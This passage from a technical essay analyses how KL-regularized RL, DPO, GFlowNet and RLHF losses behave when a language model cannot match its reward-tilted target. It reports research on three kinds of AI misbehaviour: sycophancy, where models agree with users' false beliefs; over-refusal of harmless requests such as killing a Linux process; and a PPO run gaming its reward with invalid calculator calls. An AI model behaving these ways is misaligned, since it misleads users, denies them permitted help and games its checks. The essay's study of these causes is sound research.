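The last product measures how similarly the two prompt–response pairs use the weights. With exact targets, the change is zero whenever $x$ and $x'$ are different prompts. In the two-prompt case with $\beta = 1$, raising the reward for A on prompt 1 by 0.5 raises the shared logit by 0.4. This also makes A more likely on prompt 2, where its reward is still 0.

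Answers to related prompts should therefore rise and fall together. Similarity between the answers would not be enough to confirm this, because the same reference policy and reward rule shape the target for each prompt. A better test is to change the reward on one group of prompts, hold it fixed on another, retrain, and check whether answers to the second group change. The trainer has to edit the scores directly, because fitting a learned reward model to new labels would change its scores on the second group too. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports an uneven spread of this kind. RL on plain and mathematically rewritten requests raised a behaviour most on the mathematical form, somewhat on a form rewritten as code, and barely on three others.

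Behaviour should also shift on prompts where every response earns the same reward. The target for such a prompt is the reference policy, so any lasting change is an error. Suppose A earns 1 and B earns 0 on 80 percent of prompts, both earn the same on the other 20 percent, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5 on every prompt. With one shared weight, the policy gives A a probability of 0.690 on all prompts when $\beta = 1$, and 0.9997 when $\beta = 0.1$. The whole shift comes from the prompts with unequal rewards, because the others contribute nothing to the reward gradient and the penalty on them pulls the policy back towards the reference.

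This is probably the easiest prediction to test, because finding the target doesn't require computing a normalizer. But learned reward models seldom give two responses exactly the same score, and a difference of 0.05 multiplies the target's odds by 1.6 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and by 148 when $\beta$ is 0.01. An experimenter would do better to set a constant reward by hand on some prompts.

### Good responses that disappear

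When a policy cannot cover all the good responses without also producing bad ones, reverse KL favours dropping some of the good ones, because a response that the policy never produces adds nothing to the divergence directly. Suppose a policy keeps a set of responses with total target probability $m$, preserves their relative proportions, and gives everything else zero probability. Each response it keeps has $1/m$ times its target probability, so the divergence is exactly $\log(1/m)$. Dropping half of the target's probability therefore adds 0.69 nats, while with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta = 0.01$, each percentage point of wrong answers adds about 1 nat.

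The crude two-token policy from the second section shows the switch. It chooses its second token independently of the first, and the reward is 1 if the tokens match. At $\beta = 1$, the best such policy makes all four responses equally likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, that policy loses 0.431 in value because its tokens mismatch half the time, while always writing the same matching pair loses only 0.069. The best policy therefore gives almost all its probability to one matching response, even though the target makes both equally likely.

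In a language model, this would appear as a narrower range of good answers than the target contains. But a small $\beta$ can make the target itself narrow if one good answer scores slightly above the rest. RL can also lose answers by chance, when those that appear early gain probability and crowd out the others. And without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective favors keeping the variety. The effect would be clearest among answers with identical rewards, where the target keeps the reference policy's proportions.

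### The same errors in human judgment

Psychologists have tested a theory with the same structure on people. It began with two errors that seem to contradict each other, reacting too little to the evidence and reacting too little to the prior. Ward Edwards and his students told people the mixture of red and blue poker chips in each of two kinds of bag, drew some chips from a bag, and asked which kind it was. People changed their minds less than Bayes' rule requires, an error known as conservatism. Kahneman and Tversky described a man who liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles. They told some people that he belonged to a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the numbers were reversed. The average estimates of the probability that he was an engineer were 0.50 and 0.55, although the prior odds differed by a factor of more than five. This error is known as base-rate neglect.

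*A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) explains both errors by amortization. It proposes that the brain has a shared inference network of limited capacity, which becomes more accurate on common queries than rare ones. Dasgupta's thesis, *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality*, describes the experiments in full. The model is a small neural network that receives the prior, the composition of two urns and the balls drawn, and outputs the probability of each urn. Training minimizes the average reverse KL to the Bayesian posterior.

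They measured the errors of people and networks with a regression on log-odds. If $Q$ is the reported probability, $P$ the true one, $d$ the balls drawn, and R and B the two urns, then

$$\log\frac{Q(\mathrm{R} \mid d)}{Q(\mathrm{B} \mid d)} = \alpha_P \log\frac{P(\mathrm{R})}{P(\mathrm{B})} + \alpha_L \log\frac{P(d \mid \mathrm{R})}{P(d \mid \mathrm{B})} + \text{noise}$$

Under Bayes' rule, the coefficient on the prior log-odds, $\alpha_P$, and the coefficient on the log-likelihood ratio, $\alpha_L$, are both 1. An $\alpha_P$ below 1 indicates base-rate neglect, and an $\alpha_L$ below 1 indicates conservatism. Similarly, the log-odds between two responses under the reward-tilted optimum are the sum of the reference policy's log-odds and the reward difference divided by $\beta$, each with a coefficient of 1.

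They first trained networks with two hidden units on the problems used in 15 earlier experiments. Like the people in those experiments, the networks reacted too weakly to the evidence, and more so when the sample was large or the urns were very different. They also reacted too weakly to the prior. This happened because the networks gave almost the same answer to all problems whose true log-odds were above 5, and likewise to all those below −5. Networks with eight hidden units came very close to Bayes' rule.

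They then skewed the training mix so that 90 percent of the queries had nearly equal numbers of red and blue balls, which gave little evidence about the urn. A two-unit network trained on this mix stayed accurate on problems with log-odds near zero, but its answers on the original problems were all compressed into a range of roughly −1 to 1. The errors were concentrated on rare queries, as predicted.

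Another simulation used a task in which people infer which side a biased coin favours. In an experiment by Griffin and Tversky, people responded more to the proportion of heads than to the number of spins, with coefficients of 0.81 and 0.31, whereas Bayes' rule would give 1 for both. The network's coefficients were 0.67 and 0.48. In its training problems, the proportion explained much more of the variation in the correct answer than the number of spins did, so a network with little capacity gained more by relying on the proportion.

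An online urn game tested the theory directly on 201 participants. A wheel of fortune chose one of two urns, someone drew a ball from that urn, and participants judged which urn the ball came from. For the first 80 trials, one group saw wheels that strongly favoured one urn (70 to 90 percent) and urns with nearly even colours (50 or 60 percent). The other group saw nearly even wheels and urns with mostly one colour. Everyone then faced the same two test blocks, one with each kind of trial. Forty simulated participants, each a network trained on the trials a real person had seen, took the same test.

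| First 80 trials | People: prior, $\alpha_P$ | People: evidence, $\alpha_L$ | Networks: prior, $\alpha_P$ | Networks: evidence, $\alpha_L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative wheel | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Informative urns | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Both people and networks relied more on whichever source had been informative in training. The effect was much larger in the networks, where the coefficient on the prior differed by 0.51 between the two conditions, compared with 0.10 in people. Limited capacity may not be the only reason for the networks' errors. Eighty trials is very little training, and half of the test used wheels and urns outside the range the network had seen, so some of the effect could be an optimization gap or a generalization gap. The comparison between two and eight hidden units is better evidence that capacity matters.

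A network may also ignore information that never varies during training. In a well-known puzzle, people must combine a witness's report of a taxi's colour with the share of taxis that are that colour (the base rate). When Dasgupta and colleagues trained networks on only one base rate, the networks ignored it completely. Networks trained on two base rates, 85 and 15 percent, did react to them. The thesis calls training on a single base rate an extreme assumption, made for illustration, but the result fits other experimenters' finding that people use base rates more when the rates vary within a session.

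This evidence comes from people and very small networks. It shows that limited capacity and a skewed mix of queries are enough to produce the predicted errors, but adding six hidden units removed most of them. It doesn't show whether a large language model is more like the network with two hidden units or the one with eight. The human results also have other possible explanations, so a person who neglects base rates isn't necessarily using an amortized network. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, treat base-rate neglect as an underweighting of prior information and derive from it how beliefs should depend on the order of the evidence.

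A language model starts RL as an exact copy of its prior, the reference policy, whereas the inference networks had to learn how to use the prior. We should therefore expect the language model to under-react mainly to the reward. A detail that never varies in the RL prompts would also keep the influence it had in the reference policy, apart from changes that spill over from the rest of training.

### One answer predicts another

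In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) tested the prediction that answers to related questions are correlated. They told 146 people about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general defects with probability 0.5. Any other officer defects with probability 0.7 if his superior defects and 0.3 otherwise. Participants learned what some of the officers had done and judged whether another would defect.

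Participants could use their answer to a simpler question, about a middle-ranking officer, to help answer one of the six questions, the target question. Half of them saw the simpler question before the target question, and half saw it after. Gershman and Goodman applied Bayes' rule to each person's answer to the simpler question to compute how that person should answer the target question. The correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.28 when the simpler question came first and −0.11, not significantly different from zero, when it came second. A control question with the same structure, but with no simpler question to draw on, showed no correlation in either order.

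In a second experiment, 134 new participants answered the target question faster, relative to the control question, if they had already seen the simpler one. Gershman and Goodman interpret both results as reuse, in which people store part of a calculation and retrieve it later.

A correlation of 0.28 is modest, and this kind of reuse isn't quite what the projection describes. The participants reused an answer from a few minutes earlier, whereas a language model normally treats each conversation separately, so its answers can be linked only through weights fixed during training. The same kind of test still applies, because if errors are independent, the error on one question should not help predict the error on another. For a language model, the test is whether a policy's deviation from the target on one prompt predicts its deviation on a related prompt, across several training runs.

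### Errors that the exact target would also make

A policy can also behave badly because it is close to its target. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse such a case. By sycophancy they mean agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if the response agrees and 0 if it corrects the user. They prove that the exact target changes the rate of agreement by

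$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)} = \frac{p_1\, p_0\, (m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the reference policy's probabilities of agreeing and of correcting, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the two kinds of response. The target agrees more often than the reference policy exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

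Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false claim 30 percent of the time, the reward is 0.5 for agreeing and 0 for correcting, and $\beta$ is 0.25. Then $m_1$ is $e^2$, or 7.39, and $m_0$ is 1. The formula gives an increase of 46 percentage points, so the target agrees 76 percent of the time. A policy with no shortfall would be just as sycophantic, and one that under-reacted to the reward would agree less often.

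Comparing average rewards can be misleading when $\beta$ is small, because the exponential heavily weights the best-scoring responses. Suppose that the reference policy agrees half the time, that 10 percent of agreeing responses receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, and that every correction receives 0.3. Agreement then has an average reward of 0.1, lower than the 0.3 for correction. The target agrees 46 percent of the time at $\beta = 1$, slightly less than the reference policy, but 99 percent of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. Shapira and colleagues construct a counterexample of the same type.

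They trace the bias in the reward to the people who compare responses. If the usual Bradley–Terry model of preferences describes the raters correctly, agreeing responses to a prompt get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the raters' average log-odds of choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one are positive. A rater might prefer agreement because it seems more supportive, or because the rater shares the user's misconception.

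To find out how common such a bias is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, such as a tentative suggestion of a false answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then applied best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. As $N$ grew, agreement became more frequent on the questions where agreeing responses had the higher average reward and less frequent on the others.

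The best-of-$N$ result is strong evidence that the reward alone can cause sycophancy, because the method doesn't update any weights and so an effect on one question cannot spill over to another. A policy trained with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, agreed with users more often than the same model before RL, but the cause of that increase is less clear. Shapira and colleagues report the rate over all the questions together, although the average reward favoured correction on most of them. The increase could come from a few strongly biased questions or a few very high-scoring agreeable responses, without any shortfall, or from a general habit of agreeing that the policy learned from other training prompts. Looking only at questions where $m_0$ is larger than $m_1$ would test for the shortfall. The exact target agrees less than the reference policy on those questions, so an increase in agreement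 would have to come from the shortfall.

Sharing weights could just as well reduce sycophancy. If the reward favoured agreement on 35 percent of prompts and correction on the other 65 percent, by the same amount each time, a policy with one weight for agreement would learn to agree less on every prompt. Shapira and colleagues derive their results for an exactly optimal policy and acknowledge that limits on capacity and computation could change the effects they predict.

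When the error is in the target itself, the trainer has to change the reward to fix it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change that stops agreement from rising on a prompt, which is to subtract $\beta \log (m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of every agreeing response whenever that quantity is positive. In the example with 76 percent agreement, the penalty is 0.5 and cancels the bias exactly. Because separate penalties for each prompt might generalize poorly and would take a lot of computation, they also propose a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief.

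### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Over-refusal initially looks like an ideal example of the amortization gap. A model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones that use similar words. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a common test was to ask how to kill a Linux process, and several prominent models released in 2023 refused innocuous questions because of single words such as "kill". The book adds that such refusals have since become less prominent. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that strengthening a model's training against toxic prompts can also make it reject a disproportionate number of prompts that only seem toxic. The projection would predict this if the two kinds of prompt share most of their features and the harmful ones dominate the training signal.

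Measurements of a model's hidden states, the vectors passed between its layers, also suggest that refusals spread to prompts with similar representations. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removes only the explicitly harmful words from harmful requests in the training data. The remaining text is harmless, but a model may have learned to associate it with refusal. In the hidden states, harmless requests that the model refused were closer to these leftover phrases than harmless requests that it accepted. This doesn't show that the exact target would have answered the refused requests. Safety fine-tuning can consist entirely of supervised examples, with no tilted target, and where there is a target, its reward model may confuse the same phrases with harmful ones.

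For a policy trained by RL, we therefore need to know how the reward model scores a refusal of the harmless prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference policy refuses the question about the Linux process 5 percent of the time, the trained policy refuses it 40 percent of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If a helpful answer scores 0.2 higher than a refusal, the target refuses 0.7 percent of the time, and nearly all of the trained policy's refusals are due to the shortfall. If a refusal scores 0.2 higher, the target refuses 28 percent of the time, so the reward accounts for most of the increase from 5 to 40 percent.

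Some trainers already change the reward to reduce refusals of harmless prompts. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the reward on these prompts is the average of two scores, one from a general reward model and one from a language model that judges how strongly the response refuses. Because the new reward also changes the reward-tilted optimum, a drop in refusals would not show that the earlier ones came from shared weights.

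If the reward clearly favours answering and the policy still refuses, the training runs described in the second section can separate the effect of sharing weights from other causes of a shortfall. It also helps to check that the refusal came from the policy, because chat applications often use separate safety filters that can intercept a request before it reaches the main model.

### Observations and rival explanations

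| Prediction | Observation that would support it | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors concentrate on rare prompts that resemble common ones but need different responses | Changing the mix of training prompts moves the errors, with the reward unchanged, and they persist after longer training | Too few samples of the rare prompts, or a reward model that is less accurate on them |
| The policy under-reacts to details that separate similar prompts | The log-odds of a response differ less between two near-identical prompts than they do under the targets | The reward model overlooks the detail, or training has not yet learned a faint feature |
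| Answers to different prompts become correlated | Changing the reward on one group of prompts changes answers on a group whose rewards stayed fixed | The change altered the reward on both groups, or their targets were alike from the start |
| Behaviour shifts where all responses earn the same reward | The policy departs from the reference policy on prompts with a constant reward set by hand | A learned reward has slight preferences, which a small $\beta$ magnifies |
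| Some good responses disappear | Among answers with equal rewards, some become much rarer than their proportions in the reference policy imply | The run had no KL penalty, or chance in sampling favoured the answers that appeared early |

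## Choosing a training loss when the target is out of reach

The predictions so far assume that training minimizes reverse KL, as KL-regularized RL does. Several other losses also have the tilted target as their optimum. If the policy class contains the target, the choice of loss affects only how efficiently training reaches it. If the class doesn't contain the target, every policy in it differs from the target somewhere, and the losses penalize the same error by different amounts, so different policies can minimize them even with unlimited data and a perfect optimizer.

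### Three responses and one weight

Gopalan and colleagues give a case small enough to solve by hand. A single prompt has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each changes neither people's preferences nor the target, so take the rewards to be 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy makes the responses equally likely, and the trained policy has one weight, $t$:

$$\pi_t = \frac{(e^{t},\; e^{-t},\; 1)}{1 + e^{t} + e^{-t}}$$

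At $t = 0$ this is the reference policy. A positive $t$ favours response 1, and a negative $t$ favours response 2, the best one. With $\beta = 2$, the target probabilities of the three responses are 0.307, 0.506 and 0.186. Responses 1 and 2 should both become more likely relative to response 3, but the policy can raise one of them only by lowering the other, so no value of $t$ matches the target.

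With only one prompt, the resulting loss is an approximation gap. The same algebra applies to many prompts if we replace the list of three responses with a list of all prompt–response pairs. Part of the loss can then be an amortization gap.

### Reverse KL and forward KL

For KL-regularized RL, the natural-gradient formula gives $t = -0.25$, which raises the mean reward from 1 to about 1.09. The formula is approximate at $\beta = 2$. The exact optimum is $t = -0.333$, with a mean reward of 1.127.

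If RL on the true reward finds the best policy in the class, it can't lower the mean reward below the reference policy's, however restricted the class is. The reference policy is in the class and has zero penalty, so its objective equals its mean reward. The best policy's objective is at least as high, and its mean reward is at least its objective because the penalty is never negative. The guarantee covers only the average over prompts, so training could still lower the reward on prompt 2 in the two-prompt case.

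Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi)$, averages over the target's samples instead of the policy's. A trainer minimizes it by drawing responses from the target and fine-tuning the policy to predict them, as in ordinary supervised training. But these samples are generally unavailable, as Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) note in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*. Rejection sampling can supply them but needs many draws when the reference policy rarely succeeds.

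In the three-response case, forward KL is lowest at $t = -0.303$, close to the RL optimum. The two divergences disagree more when $\beta$ is small. In the two-prompt case with $\beta = 0.1$, minimizing forward KL gives the ordinary average of the targets instead of their geometric mean. The forward-KL policy loses more value than the RL policy (0.270 against 0.200), but it answers prompt 2 correctly 20 percent of the time instead of 0.25 percent. Someone who draws ten responses to prompt 2 and checks them would find a correct one 89 percent of the time with the forward-KL policy and 2 percent of the time with the RL policy.

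Forward KL penalizes a policy heavily for missing good answers but only lightly for giving bad ones. Suppose a policy matches the target except that 10 percent of its samples are wrong answers that the target almost never produces. The forward KL is only 0.105 nats, while the reverse KL is about 10 nats if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta$ is 0.01. Now suppose the policy makes no such mistakes but gives half of the good answers a total probability of 0.001 instead of 0.5. The forward KL is then 2.76 nats and the reverse KL is 0.69 nats.

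This leniency can make training useless. The crude two-token policy, for example, cannot match its second token to its first. In the target's samples, `a` and `b` are equally common at each position, so forward KL is lowest when the policy gives them equal probability at each position. The reference policy already does this, so fine-tuning on perfect samples of the target would change nothing at any $\beta$, and half the responses would still be mismatched. RL with $\beta = 0.1$ would instead settle on one matching pair.

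### DPO as a projection of the reward

DPO trains on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one, and needs neither a reward model nor samples from the target. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which people prefer response $a$ to response $b$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,a) - r(x,b))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. It replaces the unknown reward $r$ with the policy's implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the policy's probability of $y$ to the reference policy's.

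The exact relation between the reward and its optimal policy also contains $\beta \log Z(x)$, but this term is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Training is then an ordinary classification problem of finding the weights that make the observed preferences most probable.

Gopalan and colleagues show what this procedure does when no policy in the class has the true reward as its implicit reward. With unlimited data, DPO finds the weights that minimize

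$$\sum_{x,a,b} n_{x,a,b}\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big),\; \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,a) - \hat r_\theta(x,b)\big)\Big)$$

where $n_{x,a,b}$ is the number of times the dataset compares $a$ with $b$ on prompt $x$, and each KL divergence is between two yes-or-no distributions. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can produce, and the comparison counts determine which differences in reward the projection preserves. If the true reward is in the set, the counts don't matter, provided that the comparisons link all the responses. If it isn't, they can matter a great deal.

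Suppose that the dataset compares only responses 1 and 3 in the three-response case. People prefer response 1 with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, and the policy's implicit rewards predict $\sigma(2t)$, so the loss is lowest at $t = 0.5$. The policy becomes (0.506, 0.186, 0.307), and the mean reward falls from 1 to 0.879. The policy now has the target's three probabilities, but each is on the wrong response. Neither the training curve nor a test on held-out comparisons of the same kind would reveal the problem, because the policy predicts the preference probability for responses 1 and 3 exactly.

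Earlier work found that DPO can lower the probability of a preferred response even as the gap between it and the rejected response widens. In this example, the best response becomes less likely and the second-best more likely. The calculation assumes unlimited comparisons and an exact minimum of the loss, so neither scarce data nor a poor optimizer can be the cause.

The minimizing $t$ depends on which pairs the dataset compares. It is $-0.25$ if the dataset compares only responses 1 and 2, $-1$ if it compares only 2 and 3, and $-0.213$ if it compares all three pairs equally often. It becomes positive, which is the wrong sign, once comparisons of responses 1 and 3 outnumber each of the other two kinds by more than about 3.6 to 1. Drawing pairs at random from the reference policy would not produce such an imbalance here, since that policy makes the responses equally likely, but a dataset of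 responses from other models could easily have one.

The same thing can happen across prompts, where the shortfall is an amortization gap. In the two-prompt case, users send prompt 1 four times as often as prompt 2. If people labelled equal numbers of comparisons for the two prompts, DPO would leave the shared weight at zero, so the policy would not move. If 80 percent of the comparisons came from prompt 2, the policy would give A a probability of 0.361 at $\beta = 1$, and the mean reward over real usage would fall from 0.5 to 0.417. RL avoids this as long as its training prompts appear in the same proportions as in real usage.

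Online DPO draws each pair from the current policy instead of using fixed comparison counts. In the three-response case it settles at $t = -0.280$, which is closer to the RL optimum than the result of DPO with equal counts, but it does not reach that optimum.

### The GFlowNet loss

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) is a policy that builds an object step by step and learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a given score $R$. For a language model, the object is a text. Setting $R(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ makes the tilted target the goal of training and avoids computing $Z(x)$.

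Hu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with a loss that compares every pair of positions in a sampled text of $n$ tokens. Write $y_{1:i}$ for its first $i$ tokens and $R(y_{1:i})$ for the score if the text stopped there. The loss is

$$\sum_{0 \le i < j \le n} \left( \log \frac{R(y_{1:i})\; \prod_{k=i+1}^{j} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid y_{<k})\; \pi_\theta(\text{stop} \mid y_{1:j})}{R(y_{1:j})\; \pi_\theta(\text{stop} \mid y_{1:i})} \right)^2$$

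with the prompt left out of the notation. Each term checks whether the policy's odds of stopping at position $j$ rather than at position $i$ agree with the ratio of the two scores. If the policy matches the goal, every term is zero on every text. Training can therefore use texts from any source that gives all texts some probability. Hu and colleagues mixed fresh samples from the policy, samples at a changed temperature, and a buffer of earlier texts. They attach a condition, though: the loss can reach zero everywhere only "given enough model capacity".

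A simpler loss of the same type, which looks only at complete responses, shows what happens when that condition fails:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} + c(x)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the source of the training samples, and $c(x)$ is a number fitted for each prompt during training, which equals $\log Z(x)$ at a perfect match. If the samples come from the current policy, the average gradient of this loss with respect to the weights is twice the gradient of reverse KL, so training stops at the same policies as RL. If the samples come from elsewhere, the result depends on their frequencies, as it depends on comparison counts in DPO. In the three-response case, samples from the reference policy give $t = -0.25$. If response 2 makes up one percent of the samples and the other two share the rest equally,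 the minimum is at $t = 0.417$, almost as bad as the result of DPO on comparisons of responses 1 and 3 alone.

| Loss and data | $t$ | Mean reward | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 1.000 | 0.163 |
| Reverse KL (RL) | −0.333 | 1.127 | 0.108 |
| Forward KL | −0.303 | 1.115 | 0.109 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.213 | 1.078 | 0.115 |
| DPO, only responses 1 and 3 | 0.500 | 0.879 | 0.441 |
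| Online DPO | −0.280 | 1.105 | 0.110 |
| Squared log-ratio, samples from the reference policy | −0.250 | 1.093 | 0.112 |
| Squared log-ratio, 1 percent of samples are response 2 | 0.417 | 0.893 | 0.382 |

With balanced data, the choice of training loss hardly matters in this case, and most of the lost value comes from the policy class. The choice makes a large difference when the data is lopsided.

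The language-model results of Hu and colleagues are from 2023 and cover models of at most 6 billion parameters. In one test, they asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for a random integer between 0 and 100. The KL divergence from the model's distribution to the uniform one was 3.37 before training and about 0.0001 after GFlowNet fine-tuning. PPO, with an equal reward for every valid number, left the distribution heavily skewed. But the two methods had different targets, so this result doesn't show that PPO failed to reach a target they shared. With equal rewards, the tilted target keeps the reference policy's skew among the valid numbers. RL with a KL penalty would target the uniform distribution if the reward for each valid number $y$ were $-\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$.

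They also trained the same model to solve addition and subtraction problems by writing out steps and calling a calculator. The training problems had three or four numbers, and the test included problems with five.

| Method | Accuracy, 3 numbers (%) | 4 numbers (%) | 5 numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

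The gaps are large, but the methods differ in more than their loss. The GFlowNet's buffer started with 50 worked solutions, and it performed poorly without any. PPO found texts that scored well but weren't valid calls to the calculator, because the scores, which came from a language model, didn't distinguish good working from bad. The PPO run also adjusted its KL coefficient during training, so its target kept changing. On a different task, sorting sentences from film reviews into subjective and objective, the GFlowNet did better than supervised fine-tuning with 10 labelled examples (71.4 percent against 64.3) but slightly worse with 50 (87.7 against 89.7). These experiments show that the GFlowNet loss can train a language model to imitate an awkward distribution, but not which loss makes the best compromise when the model can't match its target.

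### When the reward model is limited too

RL from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to the comparisons, then uses its scores in place of the true reward. The reward model class may or may not contain the true reward, and the policy class may or may not contain the optimal policy. Shi and colleagues compare RLHF with DPO in the four resulting cases, assuming unlimited data and exact optimization. They measure success by the KL-regularized objective under the true reward.

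| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the target | Both methods reach the target | DPO reaches the target; RLHF may fall short |
| Policy class does not contain it | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO may fall short | Either method can be better |

An accurate reward model helps RLHF because learning what people want is a separate step from choosing how a limited policy should compromise. Suppose that 98 percent of the comparisons in the three-response case are between responses 1 and 3, with 1 percent for each of the other pairs. Given unlimited data, a reward model that can score each response separately recovers the rewards 1, 2 and 0, and RL then reaches $t = -0.333$. The DPO loss on the same data has its minimum at $t = 0.45$. If the data contained no comparisons with response 2, the reward model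 could not learn that response's reward, and RLHF would lose this advantage.

DPO has the advantage instead when the policy class contains the target but the reward class is too small. DPO can then recover the target directly, while RLHF optimizes a distorted reward. Shi and colleagues take this case seriously because reward models are sometimes far smaller than policies, citing a 2022 system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy.

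When both classes are too small, the result depends on which reward is more accurate, the reward model's or the policy's implicit one. If the reward class contains exactly the implicit rewards the policy can express, RLHF and DPO produce equally good policies. In the three-response case, such a reward model could only give rewards of the form $(a, -a, 0)$. Fitting it to comparisons of responses 1 and 3 gives $(1, -1, 0)$, and RL on that reward gives $t = 0.5$, as DPO does. Shi and colleagues also construct a case of this kind in which online DPO does better than both. But when only the policy class is too small, they prove that online DPO can remain worse than RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its gradients resemble RL's.

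Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) had made a similar comparison in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* for rewards linear in some features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear up to normalization. When the true reward isn't linear, their bound for RLHF includes an error that more data cannot remove. Their bound for DPO instead includes $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the best policy in the class to the target, which they say the trainer can control by choosing $\beta$. This term is the value lost, though, and reducing $\beta$ made it larger in the two-prompt case. Raising $\beta$ shrinks it there but keeps the policy closer to the reference.

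Shi and colleagues tested their four cases on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 questions and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe responses, and used a public model that scores harmlessness as the true reward. For an accurate reward model, they gave RLHF this scorer. For a weak one, they took a copy of the fine-tuned model, added a new output layer, and trained only that layer and the last block on preference data. They trained all the weights of the strong policy but froze the first half of the weak policy's blocks. They used the online variant of DPO and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

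RLHF did better than DPO when half the policy was frozen and the reward was accurate. DPO did better when the reward model was weak, both with a full policy and with a weak one. Shi and colleagues attributed DPO's lead in the case where both the policy and the reward model were weak to how weak the reward model was.

The pattern agrees with the theory, but it doesn't establish that the frozen policy was unable to represent its target. Half of GPT-2-large is still hundreds of millions of weights, and Morris and colleagues obtained most of the benefit of full fine-tuning on school mathematics by training only 13 weights. Freezing may simply have made training harder. RLHF also clearly outperformed online DPO with nothing frozen when Shi and colleagues increased the reward scale, which they attribute to a growing error in online DPO's approximation to the RL objective. We could attribute the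 result to the frozen blocks only if freezing them widened the gap at the same reward scale. DPO's success against the weak reward model may simply reflect better labels, since Shi and colleagues define online DPO as using preferences from the true reward.

Limited data can also make DPO do worse than RLHF, even where the policy class is adequate. Shi and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies from the same starting model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, and the reward models learned the preferences better when data was scarce. The larger studies they cite in support don't separate the two causes. For example, PPO beat DPO on LLaMA models when the reward signal was perfect, but nobody had checked whether the targets were within reach.

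### Correcting DPO with extra variables

If lopsided projection is the problem, it should be possible to correct DPO without going back to RL. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response. It allows only adjustments that have no average correlation with the policy's scores. For large $\beta$, these adjustments leave the best shared policy unchanged. The sum of the implicit reward and $\delta$ can then fit people's preferences while the weights stay at the RL solution.

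In the three-response case, the scores are 1, −1 and 0, so the allowed adjustments are those with $\delta_1 = \delta_2$. Setting $\delta_3$ to zero and calling the common value $a$, the fit to the true rewards requires

$$2t + a = 1, \qquad -2t + a = 2$$

which gives $a = 1.5$ and $t = -0.25$, the first-order RL solution. The comparison counts no longer affect the answer. But the second equation comes from comparisons that involve response 2. If the data compares only responses 1 and 3, every value of $t$ satisfies the remaining equation with a suitable $a$, and AuxDPO cannot determine the policy. It removes the dependence on how often each comparison occurs, but it still needs comparisons that link all the responses.

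For language models, Gopalan and colleagues attach two adjustable numbers to each training pair. They can compute the allowed adjustments exactly with a small adapter, but with a large model they add a penalty on each batch that discourages correlation with the scores.

The experiments compared AuxDPO with DPO and two other variants, IPO and DPOP, by fully fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with each and testing it on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. One set of runs trained on 80 percent of a benchmark and tested on the rest. Another trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, so that the test questions came from a different source than the training data.

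| Method | MMLU-Pro accuracy after training on UltraFeedback (%) | After training on MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.37 | 25.37 |
| DPO | 27.06 | 46.60 |
| IPO | 31.73 | 47.17 |
| DPOP | 32.64 | 48.25 |
| AuxDPO | 39.26 | 51.95 |

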